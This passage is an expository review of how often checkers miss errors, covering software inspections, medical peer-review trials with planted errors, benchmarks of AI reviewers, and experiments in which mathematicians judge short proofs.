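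The professionals' 5.0% is a share of all known faults, whereas Votta's 5% is a share of the faults that the inspection found. The professional teams found only about 27% of the known faults, so the 5.0% gained in meetings made up nearly a fifth of everything they reported. Even so, the final list was no longer than it had been before the meetings.

The same figures imply that the average reader working alone missed more than half of the faults. Before the meeting, the three members of an average professional team had together found about 28% of the faults, so the average member must have found at least a third of that, or about 9%, and at most the full 28%. For students, the range is about 15% to 44%.

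Meetings mattered much more in the compiler trial than in Votta's study. Porter and colleagues thought this might be because Votta's study concerned designs, which reviewers may prepare for more carefully than for code. McCarthy and colleagues noticed that meeting gains tended to be high for particular developers, and asked developers how they worked. Some looked for faults while reading the code beforehand and reported them at the meeting. Others read only to familiarise themselves with the code, as Fagan had prescribed, and started looking for faults at the meeting. The second group will find more faults at meetings whether or not meetings are a good way to find them.

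There was also little sign that discussion exposed the defects. McCarthy and colleagues checked an observer's notes from the compiler meetings. Of the new defects that the notes covered well enough to judge, only 30% had come up during or just after a visible group discussion. The observer could have missed subtler effects, such as a remark that helped somebody half an hour later. But many of the gains may have come from giving each reviewer a second look at the code.

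Porter and Votta describe a test of whether a second search without a meeting works as well as a meeting. The participants were 21 graduate students and 27 professional developers. Some teams prepared and then searched for faults together, while members of other teams searched alone and then met. Members of a third group searched alone twice and never met. The third group found the most faults, because its members found more new ones in their second search than the other teams did at their meetings.

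Meetings filter out false alarms. In the compiler trial, they removed about 26% of the problems on a typical reviewer's list, so the author didn't have to deal with them. But a team can also vote down a real fault that only one person has seen.

### How much reviewers differ

Porter and Votta summarise a later statistical analysis of the compiler trial. The size of the code, what it did and which reviewers inspected it accounted for 50% of the variation in results between inspections. The structure of the process, including team size and the number of sessions, accounted for 3%.

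Two of the three factors behind the 50% describe the code, so the figure does not measure reviewers' skill. Long or complicated code contains more defects, so equally good reviewers will find more in it. The analysis and the improvement from scenarios both suggest that managers who want to catch more defects should think about who reads the code and how they read it before they rearrange the meetings.

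Comparing reviewers directly requires giving them all the same code. In one experiment, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known security holes. The holes were of three common types, including one that lets an attacker insert commands into a database query. Every developer missed at least one of the seven holes, or 14%.

More experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate or effective. This may be because developers spend most of their time on the job writing code, which they can do for years without learning to recognise a particular kind of attack. Employers might therefore gain little by choosing security reviewers by seniority.

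Reviewers who reported more real holes also tended to report more false ones, so some of the difference between reviewers may have come from how readily they reported anything suspicious. The compiler trial produced four false alarms for each real defect, which gives some idea of how much work a reviewer who reports every doubtful line could create for others.

### People reviewing AI-written code

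The checkers in these experiments read work written by other people. Several studies from 2026 examine cases where an AI system wrote the work, or where the reviewer thinks it did. They measure success at programming tasks, attention, preferences and recollections, but not the share of errors that reviewers miss.

*When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers put bugs into AI-written code before students saw it. It involved 917 students and 2,636 sessions, 89.57% of which ended in success. A session could go through several rounds, so a student who accepted faulty code at first could still succeed later, and the success rate is therefore not the share of bugs caught. Most of the planted bugs were small, local changes, and planted errors tend to be easier to find than natural ones. The participants were students, who may do better or worse than working programmers.

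In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) studied 32 software practitioners averaging seven years in the industry. Each reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines, with up to ten minutes per file, while a device tracked their eyes. People had written all of the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated and varied which ones.

The participants spent longer looking at labelled code, up to 60% longer when it was complex. Their eyes jumped about as far from one point to the next as they did without the label, which Khojah and colleagues take to mean that they read no more thoroughly. The researchers had planted faults in the files, but they didn't score how many the participants found, and told them beforehand that nobody would assess their performance. We therefore don't know whether the extra time helped them find more faults.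 Khojah and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people who looked longer at buggy code found more bugs, but people also stare at a bug once they have noticed it, so that correlation doesn't show that looking longer helps.

A label can also change which code people choose. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) showed four real security holes to 111 master's students and 14 professionals. For each hole, the participants picked the better of two fixes, one written by GPT-4o and the other by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both fixes compiled and passed the relevant tests. The researchers then falsely told the participants that a person had written one of the fixes and an AI system the other, and let them change their choice.

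Some participants switched to the fix they now believed a person had written, and a few admitted to the bias. Most ignored the information. The code hadn't changed, so those who switched because of the label were judging the supposed author rather than the fix. The experiment didn't measure how often people approved a fix that didn't work, because it recorded which fix they preferred, and a reviewer can prefer one of two fixes even if both are bad.

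In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 116 professional developers in Bangladesh about their work with AI coding tools. All but one (99.1%) said they had accepted AI-written code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. The figure doesn't show how often this happened, because a developer who had done it once would give the same answer as one who did it regularly. It also relies on self-report, so it can't include bugs that nobody has discovered yet. Developers who said they read the code carefully reported accepting fewer bugs, but both measures are self-reported.

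Fagan's inspection meetings depended on a reader, usually the coder, who could paraphrase every piece of the program for the rest of the team. Developers who submit AI-written code may not be able to do this. In the survey by Latif and colleagues, 93.1% of the developers agreed that an AI system had solved a problem for them in a way they couldn't afterwards explain. If the developer can't explain the code, another member has to work out what it does before the team can start looking for errors.

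## Trials with errors planted in manuscripts

In the late 1990s, editors at medical journals began testing their referees with manuscripts in which they had planted errors. The average referee missed between two thirds and three quarters of these errors. Teams of professional developers did about as badly in Porter and Votta's experiment with requirements documents, although the faults in those documents had occurred naturally.

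### Three medical trials

The first test took place at the BMJ, a general medical journal. Godlee (1998), in *Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers*, took a paper that the journal had accepted, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who returned reports commented on an average of two weaknesses. Smith (1997), in *Peer review*, an editorial in the BMJ, reports that nobody found more than five and 16% found none.

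Godlee mainly tested whether reviewers do better when they don't know who wrote the paper or when they have to sign their reports. Neither made a significant difference. One group received the paper as an ordinary submission and didn't know it was a test, but its members didn't do significantly better than the others. The poor results are therefore probably not due to reviewers taking less care over a test than over real work. Reviewers who didn't know who wrote the paper found about as many weaknesses but were less likely to recommend rejection, so their verdicts evidently depended on more than the number of errors they noticed.

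William Baxt and colleagues (1998) sent reviewers for *Annals of Emergency Medicine* a manuscript with 10 major and 13 minor errors. The 203 reviewers who replied missed about two thirds of the major errors.

For the largest of the three trials, again at the BMJ, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004, *Effects of training on quality of peer review*) made three manuscripts from published reports of randomised trials. They chose trials about ways of organising clinical work, which reviewers from any medical specialty could follow. They removed the authors' names, changed the titles and added nine major and five minor errors to each manuscript, then sent the manuscripts out one at a time over several months. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008, *What errors do peer reviewers detect*) later analysed which errors the 607 reviewers had found.

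| Trial | Errors planted | Average found | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Godlee | 8 | 2 | 75% |
| Baxt | 10 major | about a third | about 67% |
| Schroter and colleagues, first paper | 9 major | 2.58 | 71% |
| Second paper | 9 major | 2.71 | 70% |
| Third paper | 9 major | 3.0 | 67% |

Some of the reviewers were trained before they read the second and third papers, so only the results for the first paper show how the whole group did without training.

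Even these rates may be too high for the journal's referees as a whole, because fewer than half of the reviewers considered by Schroter and colleagues agreed to take part. Those who dropped out after the first paper had found an average of 2.11 of its major errors, compared with 2.67 for those who stayed. If the people who never volunteered resemble those who dropped out, they would also find fewer errors.

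Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues (2016) report in *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* that the reviewers spent just under two hours on a manuscript. That is not especially hasty, though it is somewhat less than the three hours Leike allows for a NeurIPS review.

In all three papers, reviewers caught biased randomisation more often than any other error. In a randomised trial, chance alone should decide which patients get which treatment. Otherwise, the groups may differ from the start, and the comparison between them may mean very little. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection pointed out this error, but fewer than 40% of the others did. Reviewers were particularly likely to miss errors related to the study's context.

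Schroter and colleagues thought all three papers were bad enough to reject. For the first paper, which had nine major errors, 70% of the reviewers who stayed in the trial recommended rejection, as did 58% of those who later dropped out.

### What training changed

After the first paper, Schroter and colleagues invited one group of reviewers to a full day of training. They posted a self-taught package based on the same materials to a second group, and gave a third group no training. Both kinds of training covered what editors want from a review and how to appraise a randomised trial.

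Two or three months later, the reviewers read the second paper. Those with the self-taught package found 3.14 of its nine major errors, those invited to the training day 2.96, and the untrained group 2.13. Training therefore lowered the miss rate from 76% to about 66%. On the third paper, about six months after the training, the two trained groups found 3.37 and 3.18 errors, and the untrained group 2.71. This gap was smaller, and it was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for how well each group did at the start. About four fifths of those who had the training expected their reviews to improve.

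Training had a clearer effect on verdicts. On the second paper, 92% of the self-taught group and 84% of the group invited to the training day recommended rejection, compared with 76% of the untrained group. On the third paper, 91% of the self-taught group recommended rejection, compared with 74% of the untrained group. An editor might care more about this than about one extra error caught. But every paper in the trial deserved rejection, so the results can't show whether training helped reviewers tell bad papers from good ones or just made them harsher.

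Bruce and colleagues combined the results of several other trials of training and found no improvement in the quality of reviews. In a Cochrane review of ten randomised trials, Hesselberg, Dalsbø and colleagues concluded that training may bring little or no improvement. However, nearly all the training that Bruce and colleagues examined was brief. Schroter and colleagues mention earlier observational research in which people with extended training in epidemiology and statistics wrote better reviews, though better reviewers may be more likely to seek such training.

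### Beginners with a structured tool

Another approach is to give reviewers a narrower job. Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, recruited 119 junior researchers who had never reviewed a randomised trial. Each took an online training module and then spent no more than half an hour checking one manuscript with a tool called COBPeer.

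The tool consists of yes-or-no questions about nine domains. Eight come from CONSORT, a guideline on what the report of a randomised trial should include, such as how the researchers assigned patients to groups and what harms occurred. For the ninth, the reviewer compares the manuscript with the trial's public registration to see whether the authors changed the main outcome they had promised to measure. Nobody planted errors in these manuscripts. Two experienced researchers assessed each one independently and settled their disagreements, and Chauvin and colleagues treated the result as the right answer. They also collected the journal reviewers' reports on the same manuscripts.

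The beginners judged 6.39 of the nine domains correctly on average, and the journals' reviewers 5.03. The difference looks much larger in the detection rates for the eight CONSORT domains:

| | Beginners with COBPeer | Journals' usual reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequately reported domains missed | 14% | 80% |
| Adequately reported domains wrongly flagged | 39% | 23% |
| Switched main outcomes missed | 39% | 89% |

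The usual reviewers raised concerns about 20% of the domains that the two experienced researchers judged inadequately reported and 23% of those they judged adequately reported. The reviewers' concerns therefore had practically no relation to the researchers' judgments, even though Chauvin and colleagues combined all the first-round reports on each manuscript and counted a concern if any reviewer had raised it.

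The published figures imply that about 40% of the CONSORT domains were inadequately reported and about 30% of the trials had switched outcomes. If so, a reviewer who reported no problems at all would have been right about roughly 5.5 of the nine domains, more than the average of 5.03 under the usual process.

The comparison shows that inexperienced people can find most of the gaps of a particular kind if someone tells them exactly what to look for. Porter and Votta's scenario readers, who each searched for one class of fault, had a similar advantage. The comparison doesn't show that the beginners were better referees, because they answered a fixed list of questions, while the journals' reviewers had to judge the whole paper and nobody had asked them to go through these nine domains. The beginners' low miss rate also came with more false alarms.

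### Whether reviewers stop early

Smith wrote that one might read Godlee's trial as showing that peer review "does not work". When Smith made a similar argument in *Times Higher Education* years later, Wells and Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, each replied with a letter to the magazine. Greenhalgh had been one of the reviewers in the trial without knowing it.

Greenhalgh told the editors that the paper would probably never be publishable, listed three of its fatal flaws and offered to supply more on request, but the editors never asked. Greenhalgh suspected that many other reviewers would also "fire a quick paragraph to hole the paper below the waterline" and get back to work. A reviewer who listed only three flaws would have scored at most three out of eight, no matter how many errors they had seen. Schroter and colleagues accept that some of their reviewers may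 have stopped once they had enough to recommend rejection.

The objection that reviewers may stop reporting errors once they have enough to reject a paper is a good one, but it can't explain all of the misses. Reviewers who didn't recommend rejection had less reason to stop, and Schroter and colleagues found that they reported even fewer errors than the rest. On the first paper, at least 30% of reviewers didn't recommend rejection, and they must have missed more than 71% of the nine major errors on average. Even if everyone else had noticed all nine, including those they didn't report, reviewers as a whole would still have missed more than 21%. The true figure is probably much closer to 71%, since it is hard to believe that most of the reviewers who recommended rejection saw every error.

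Stopping early matters less if the editor only has to accept or reject the paper, because one fatal flaw is enough to reject it. But if the editor sends the paper back for revision, the author may fix the three errors on the list and return it with the other six still in it.

Reviewers may also check a paper less carefully when they like its result. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises a trial in which 210 reviewers for two orthopaedics journals read one of two versions of a paper. The versions differed only in whether the main finding was positive or showed no difference between treatments. Reviewers found more errors in the no-difference version, gave its methods lower scores and were less likely to recommend publishing it. Since the methods were identical, reviewers of the positive version must have overlooked or excused errors that similar reviewers found.

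### Planted errors and natural ones

The manuscripts in these trials were unusual. The BMJ doesn't normally send its reviewers papers with nine major errors, and some reviewers in the training trial looked up the literature and discovered that the papers came from published articles. A few assumed that the work must be good because it had been published, while others realised that somebody had tampered with it and searched harder.

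The evidence doesn't suggest that reviewers catch natural errors more often than planted ones. The usual reviewers in the COBPeer study missed 80% of the real gaps in reporting. Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015), in *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, found an even higher miss rate for plain contradictions. They asked 260 people to search the tables and figures of a published study of stem-cell treatment for heart failure. The study contained 39 discrepancies (pairs of statements that couldn't both be true), even though it had been through peer review, published criticism and a second statistical review.

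Many of these errors could be found with arithmetic alone. One table listed a condition as affecting 18.1% of 200 patients, which is impossible because each patient makes up 0.5%. Elsewhere, a measurement that fell from 1,546 to 1,539 was listed as having changed by −29.3. Some patients appeared to have been tested after they had died or dropped out of the study.

The readers missed 95.3% of the discrepancies, and 62% of readers found none. Only 18% noticed the discrepancy that was found most often. Nobody noticed that the figures implied a patient had scored −24.8 on a heart-failure severity scale that has no negative values.

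Half of these readers were medical students, and the typical reader who recorded a time spent only 20 minutes on the task, so 95% is too high an estimate of a careful referee's miss rate. Cole and colleagues report that readers who had published research and spent at least the typical time still missed 88.5% of the discrepancies. Many participants admitted afterwards that they had been reading for the study's conclusions, even though the instructions told them to look for discrepancies. One reader found 26 of the 39 discrepancies, so it was possible to find most of them.

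This experiment can't show that natural errors are harder to find than planted ones in general, because it differed from the BMJ trials in the readers, the time and the kind of error. But it counts against the idea that the trials underestimated referees by using unnatural errors.

A more basic objection is that counting errors doesn't measure what refereeing is for. Greenhalgh thinks the BMJ's editors treated refereeing as a technical task, when it is a matter of interpretation and judgement. Reviewers also help authors improve their papers. Hopewell (2014) compared trial reports before and after review and found that most of the changes reviewers had asked for were helpful, although many of the published versions still lacked important details. These are fair reasons for journals to keep using referees, but they don't justify assuming that a published paper has been checked for errors.

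### AI reviewers on planted errors

In 2025 and 2026, researchers also tested AI reviewers on manuscripts with planted errors. Detection rates ranged from almost zero to 81%, depending on the model, its instructions and how well the researchers had hidden the errors.

In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) planted errors in papers accepted by a leading machine-learning conference. They had AI models rewrite passages so that one of the paper's main claims no longer held, then filtered out trivial changes, which left 713 altered papers. They then asked five models to list the passages most likely to contain the error. GPT-5 did best, but the error was in its top ten passages only 39.1% of the time, and in its top three only 19.2%.

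The models in some other tests did worse. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review*, planted 145 errors in 55 conference submissions and made sure a reader could detect each one, usually because a contradictory statement remained elsewhere in the paper. Two freely downloadable models found 12.1% of them. Adding an instruction to cross-check the paper's numbers and figures raised this to 22.2%. The models also judged quality poorly, giving every group of papers an average score between 7.0 and 8.1 out of 10, including the clear rejections, which human reviewers had scored at 3.4.

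In *ProReviewer*, Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026) built an AI reviewer that logs a paper's claims and later checks them. It identified 27% of a set of planted logical errors, while the best rival they tested identified 21%. Their main version used a small model, and both of Alharbi's models were well behind the best available in 2026, so these results are a poor guide to what current systems can do.

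*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (November 2026) tested stronger systems on 15 recent papers in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning. The researchers planted 357 errors of four types and three levels of severity, with at most four in each copy of a paper. Skepthical, which the researchers built themselves and which combines models from three companies, did best on the astrophysics papers, finding 70.6% of the errors. On the machine-learning papers, GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions found 81.1%.

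These are the lowest miss rates that any of the twelve systems achieved on each type of error:

| Type of error | Astrophysics | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | 53% | 40% |
| Numbers | 9% | 9% |
| Mathematics | 24% | 9% |
| General | 18% | 16% |

A citation error misrepresents what another paper found, so a reviewer may have to read that paper to notice it. Skepthical always retrieves the cited papers. Claude Code, an AI agent, could also have retrieved them but never did. In astrophysics manuscripts, Skepthical caught 46.7% of the citation errors, and no other system caught more than 26.7%.

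Like the beginners with COBPeer, the weaker systems missed fewer errors when told in detail what to check. When the researchers asked only for a referee report on the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. With 978 lines of instructions, Gemini found 37.3%, while GPT-5.5 hardly improved. The same instructions raised Claude Code's detection rate from 28.8% to 61.0%. Claude Code could run calculations in both cases, but it wrote programs to check the papers' numbers only when it had the longer instructions.

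### Pooling and omissions

Different AI reviewers find different errors, so combining their reports helps. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) tested eleven systems on ten psychology papers with ten planted errors each. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 of the 100 errors and the worst caught 30, but together the systems caught 93. Running the same model three times caught no more errors than running it once.

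The benchmark's author, Paul Litvak, found that his first set of errors was too easy for the models, so he revised them several times to make them harder. The figure of 71 therefore depends on his choice of errors as well as on GPT-5.5's ability. The paper also cites a similar test across eight research fields, in which the best system found 71.6% of the planted errors. The two figures are probably close by coincidence, since the rate depends so much on how difficult the errors are.

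No system caught the remaining seven errors, all of which Litvak had made by deleting something from the paper rather than inserting a mistake. In one case, Litvak deleted the statement that the researchers had registered their plans in advance and reported every measure they took. Without it, a reader can't rule out that they tried many analyses and published the ones that worked. Litvak thinks a careful reviewer would have asked about this. However, plenty of sound papers have no such statement, and it is debatable whether leaving it out is an error.

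If the eleven systems had missed errors independently, there would have been less than a 2% chance that any of the 100 errors would escape them all. Seven did, so the systems tend to miss the same errors. Some overlap was inevitable because several were versions of the same model, but the systems came from at least five companies. A capture–recapture estimate based on their reports could not have detected those seven errors.

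### False alarms and the missing human comparison

GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten psychology papers, or about 51 per paper, and caught 71 planted errors. Litvak didn't check whether the other comments were right, so the benchmark has no rate of false alarms. Some surely were right, since the original papers had flaws of their own. The systems that caught more errors generally made more comments, so part of their lead may have come from commenting more. Godlee and Schroter didn't count their referees' false alarms either.

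The November 2026 audit measured false alarms on unaltered copies of the papers. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the objections were clearly false. The leading models' objections to the mathematics were false much more often, at 30% for astrophysics papers and 67% for machine learning papers. AI models and automated calculations decided which objections were false, and doubtful cases didn't count as false alarms, so the true rates could be higher.

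AI systems may well now check papers better than people do for some kinds of error, but GPT-5.5's 71% can't be compared directly with the 29% that the BMJ's reviewers caught in their first paper. Those reviewers read different papers with different errors, more than twenty years earlier, and no human referees read the altered papers that the AI systems reviewed in any of these benchmarks. Litvak threw out the first set of psychology errors because AI models found them too easily, without finding out how many a human referee would have caught.

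## Experiments in which mathematicians judge proofs

In two experiments, mathematicians read three short arguments that contained clear mistakes, and every mathematician rejected all three. The BMJ's reviewers did much worse, but they had to read whole papers, while these arguments were at most nine lines long. The mathematicians disagreed about some of the other arguments, but not necessarily because any mathematician had made an error.

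### What checking a proof involves

One of the arguments is meant to prove that, for any whole number n, if 3 divides n², then 3 divides n. It goes roughly like this: suppose n² = 3x for some whole number x. Then n × n = 3x. Thus 3 divides n.

The argument gives no reason for its last step, so a reader has to think of one to decide whether the step follows. The reader can use the well-known theorem that if a prime number divides the product of two whole numbers, it divides at least one of them. The reader must then check that the theorem applies, which it does because 3 is prime. The same argument with 4 in place of 3 would look just as good, but its conclusion would be false, since 4 divides 6² = 36 but doesn't divide 6.

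A gap in a proof may or may not be an error, so the reader also has to decide whether the author was entitled to leave the reason out. Ordinary proofs omit many reasons because writing out every step would make them too long to follow. Authors normally skip what they expect their readers to fill in easily, which depends on who the readers are.

### Two experiments with short arguments

For *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?* (2008), Weber watched eight mathematicians at a regional American university think aloud as they checked proofs. All eight did research and had refereed for journals, but none specialised in number theory, the subject of the arguments. They first read four attempts at the theorem about 3, supposedly by students. They then had 45 minutes for up to four harder arguments, supposedly written for a journal.

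Four years later, in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock gave 12 mathematicians and 18 first-year students at Loughborough University five of the same arguments and a new one from calculus. The participants read on a screen with hidden cameras that tracked their eyes.

These are the numbers who called each argument valid:

| Argument | Weber's 8 mathematicians | Inglis and Alcock's 12 mathematicians | Their 18 students |
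|---|---|---|---|
| Muddled odd and even cases (flawed) | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Assumes its own conclusion (flawed) | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Infinitely many primes (flawed) | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Proof by contradiction | 7 | 7 | 11 |
| Unstated reason, described above | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Calculus | not used | 6 | 11 |

Everyone else called the argument invalid except one of Weber's mathematicians, who said that whether the argument with the unstated reason was valid depended on what the student had been taught.

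The argument about primes has the subtlest of the three clear mistakes. It is meant to show that infinitely many primes leave remainder 1 when divided by 4, as 5, 13 and 17 do. If there were only finitely many, their product plus 4 would also leave remainder 1, and none of them would divide it. A contradiction would follow if every number that leaves remainder 1 had a prime factor that does too, but this is false, because 9 leaves remainder 1 and its only prime factor is 3. The theorem is true, so a reader who judged the argument by whether its conclusion was plausible would have accepted it.

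The 20 mathematicians rejected the flawed arguments in all 60 cases. The students accepted them in 28 of 54 cases (52%), about the rate expected from guessing. Both groups spent about the same time reading, but the students gave 55% of their time to formulae, compared with 45% for the mathematicians. The mathematicians' eyes moved from one line to another about 50% more often, and most of the extra movements were between neighbouring lines. In the argument about primes, the mathematicians looked back at the previous line especially often when a step needed a reason that the argument didn't give. Inglis and Alcock think they were trying to work out the missing reasons.

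These experiments don't show that mathematicians have a miss rate near zero. The mathematicians only had to say whether an argument was valid, and someone can reject an argument without finding its actual mistake. The BMJ's reviewers missed 71% of the major errors in their first paper, but most of them still recommended rejecting it. The mathematicians also knew that their task was to judge validity, and they had very little text to search.

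The mathematicians were less sure about longer arguments. One of Weber's harder arguments was a correct 20-line proof about perfect numbers, which are numbers that equal the sum of their smaller divisors. Four of the eight mathematicians accepted it. The other four got stuck on one step; three of them gave no verdict and the fourth called the proof "probably valid". Only two of the eight finished all four harder arguments in the time allowed.

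### How they decided that a step was right

Weber counted 225 occasions on which a mathematician read a claim that could be right or wrong. They accepted 122 of these claims at once, rejected 20 and couldn't decide about 6. They accepted the other 77 after some thought, but in only 15 of those cases did they work out what amounted to a proof. In 33 cases they made do with an informal reason, and in 19 they relied on examples. (The other ten fitted no category.)

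One mathematician, for instance, wondered whether every whole number is an odd number multiplied by a power of 2 (including 1). They tried several numbers, said that 6 is "2 cubed times 3", which is actually 24, and decided that the claim sounded reasonable. The claim is true. In two cases a single example was enough.

Weber suggests that the mathematicians may have seen how to turn their examples into a proof, or may have been content with being fairly sure. Checking examples is a sensible way to get through a proof quickly, and it didn't lead them to accept any of the flawed arguments. It may be less reliable when an author has come to believe a false claim by testing it on a few easy numbers, because a checker who tries the same numbers will come to believe it too.

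### Larger groups

Inglis and Alcock's mathematicians split six to six over the calculus argument. The usual formula for the integral of xᵏ is xᵏ⁺¹/(k + 1) plus a constant. It fails when k = −1 because it divides by zero, and the correct answer is then the natural logarithm, ln x. The argument uses a constant that turns the formula into (xᵏ⁺¹ − 1)/(k + 1), then shows that this approaches ln x as k approaches −1. Its conclusion is that the integral of 1/x is ln x plus a constant.

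The conclusion is true, but the argument relies on several unstated assumptions. One is that if one function approaches another, their integrals do too, which is true here but not in general. One mathematician complained that the argument didn't make clear how it defined e and the logarithm, but added "I bet it works". Another thought it "probably valid" but disliked the number of hidden assumptions.

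Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, then asked 109 research mathematicians to judge one argument from undergraduate calculus. They too disagreed substantially about whether it was valid. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it, and those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it. Most of those who accepted it didn't change their minds when the researchers showed them an objection that other mathematicians had raised.

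Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, gave 94 mathematicians five arguments of different kinds to judge. There was a strong consensus that the ordinary proofs were valid, but the mathematicians disagreed about an argument that relied on a computer and one that consisted of a picture. The picture was meant to show that the square of any odd number leaves remainder 1 when divided by 8. When asked for a definite verdict on it, 38% said it was not a valid proof.

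The consensus that the ordinary proofs were valid is reassuring, but those proofs were in fact valid, so it doesn't show how many of the 94 would have noticed a mistake in one.

### Errors or different standards

If two experts apply the same standard to the same argument and reach opposite verdicts, at least one of them is wrong. The share of wrong verdicts in a group is therefore at least as large as the minority's share. When 12 mathematicians split six to six, at least six are wrong, and when they split seven to five, at least five are. The true number is higher if the majority is wrong, and even a unanimous group can share an error.

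But if the experts apply different standards, they may disagree without any of them being wrong. One may ask whether a competent reader could complete the argument, and another whether the author has completed it.

The best evidence that mathematicians apply different standards comes from the argument with the unstated reason. All eight of Weber's mathematicians noticed that the reason was missing and knew a theorem that would supply it, but they disagreed about whether a student on an introductory course could use that theorem without mentioning it. One pointed out that it would be silly to set the problem to a class that already knew the theorem, so the student had presumably skipped the hard part. Five rejected the argument and two accepted it, but neither verdict counts as a missed error because they had all seen the gap.

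Some disagreements were about style. Five of Inglis and Alcock's 12 mathematicians rejected the proof by contradiction, which earlier researchers had considered perfectly good. One of the five rejected it because its author had most of the right ingredients but hadn't put them in the right order or explained them. If the earlier researchers were right, the rejections were false alarms by the usual standard of validity, but they might be fair marks for a badly written answer. The mathematicians in Weber and Czocher's study knew that many colleagues might judge the unusual arguments differently, and thought their own verdicts depended on context.

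The calculus arguments are harder to interpret. Inglis and Alcock reasoned that if some mathematicians had just overlooked a problem, they would quickly agree with the others after discussing it. The experiment by Inglis and colleagues came close to testing this, and most people kept their verdicts, which is evidence that they had different standards. The difference between pure and applied mathematicians is also evidence of this, since the two groups may be used to different amounts of detail.

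However, someone can overlook a gap and, after learning about it, decide that it doesn't matter. That person has both missed something and applied a lenient standard. People may also defend a verdict just because they have already given it. Pure mathematicians may be better at spotting gaps in this kind of argument, as well as stricter about them. Those who rejected the argument were more confident, as you would expect if they had found a definite problem that the others hadn't noticed. But some of the others might have been less confident because they saw the gap and weren't sure how serious it was.

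Differing standards probably explain most of the disagreement about the student's argument, but some checkers may well have missed problems in the calculus arguments. In a better test, people who accept an argument would list its gaps and fill them before seeing anyone else's objection. Otherwise, we can't tell whether a checker who answered "valid" saw the gap and knew how to fill it or never saw it.

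### What journal referees check

The mathematicians in these experiments mostly went through the arguments line by line. Greiffenhagen (2023) found in *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* that journal referees often don't do this. The study drew on 95 interviews, nearly all with journal editors, and about 100 referees' reports on correctness.

Referees told Greiffenhagen that they look for the overall structure of a proof, then concentrate on the steps that matter most. One referee, who had already thought about the problem and knew where the difficulty lay, would open a 70-page paper at page 37. Referees also read closely when a result looks too strong for the methods used. They spend less time on parts that look plausible, and sometimes less on work by authors they trust. One referee of a 34-page paper found the first part so good that they "simply believed the second part".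 Greiffenhagen also cites an earlier survey of 13 editors, only about half of whom expected referees to check every detail.

These accounts rely on memory, and mathematicians don't always describe their reading accurately. Several of Weber's participants said they read a proof quickly for its structure before checking the details. Inglis and Alcock found no sign of this. The mathematicians in their study typically took half their reading time to reach the last line, and one who claimed to skim proofs first had not done so. But mathematicians have much more reason to skim a 70-page paper than a nine-line argument.

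Concentrating on the difficult steps is probably the best use of a referee's time. It works less well for errors in steps that look routine to the author, because those steps are likely to look routine to a referee with the same training. One interviewee said that mistakes "have to be hidden somewhere, because at least the author cannot see them".

Referees spend much longer on their task than the people in the experiments did. Greiffenhagen's interviewees put the average at eight to ten hours, and some had spent 50 hours on a single paper. Inglis and Alcock's figures imply that their mathematicians read all six arguments in about 13 minutes. Refereeing is so laborious that most mathematics journals use only one referee for correctness, so nobody can use capture–recapture to estimate what the referee missed.

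Referees can also report that they can't follow a step, instead of calling a proof valid or invalid. They do this more often than they find an outright mistake that ruins a result, which is rare. The author then either explains the step or discovers that it doesn't work. Nick Katz, one of the referees of Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, regularly emailed Wiles questions of this kind. Wiles answered them easily until one exposed a fundamental flaw. Katz had earlier attended Wiles's lectures on the proof without noticing the flaw.

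This exchange shows how sending back whatever is unclear can uncover an error that neither person had seen. But other errors described in the interviews got through refereeing. One mathematician found a fatal mistake in their own paper while correcting the page proofs, after the referee had passed it. Editors said that authors find more of the errors in their papers than anyone else does, often when they try to use the result again. Serious mistakes may seem rare in refereeing partly because referees miss them, but the interviews can't be used to calculate a miss rate because the total number of mistakes is unknown.

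Sometimes the author and the checkers never agree. One interviewee had worked with a colleague for weeks on a paper that they both believed was wrong, without finding the mistake. In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki posted a claimed proof of the abc conjecture, a famous problem in number theory, and in 2021 a journal whose chief editor is Mochizuki published it. Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix argued that it was not a proof. When Greiffenhagen wrote about the dispute in 2023, some mathematicians believed the proof, others thought it was flawed, and many had suspended judgement. Scholze and Stix didn't just want more detail, so it is hard to attribute the dispute to different standards, and at least one side had made an error.

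## Comparing production and checking by the same people or models

In most finished work, including mathematical papers, the authors have already fixed the errors they noticed. The remaining errors are therefore mainly ones they overlooked, and a checker with similar training may well overlook them too. This selection effect makes a checker's miss rate depend partly on who has already read the work.

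### Errors that survive the author

Suppose the first draft of a program contains 100 errors. A competent reader has a 90% chance of spotting each of the 60 easy ones and a 10% chance of spotting each of the 40 hard ones. A colleague reading this draft would find 58 errors on average and miss 42%. But if the author reads it first and removes 58 errors, 6 easy and 36 hard ones remain. The colleague, reading just as well as before, would then find only about 9 of the 42 and miss 79%.

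More generally, suppose the author and the checker each have the same chance of spotting a given error, and that this chance has mean m and variance v across all the errors. The checker's detection rate for the errors that survive the author is then

m − v/(1 − m).

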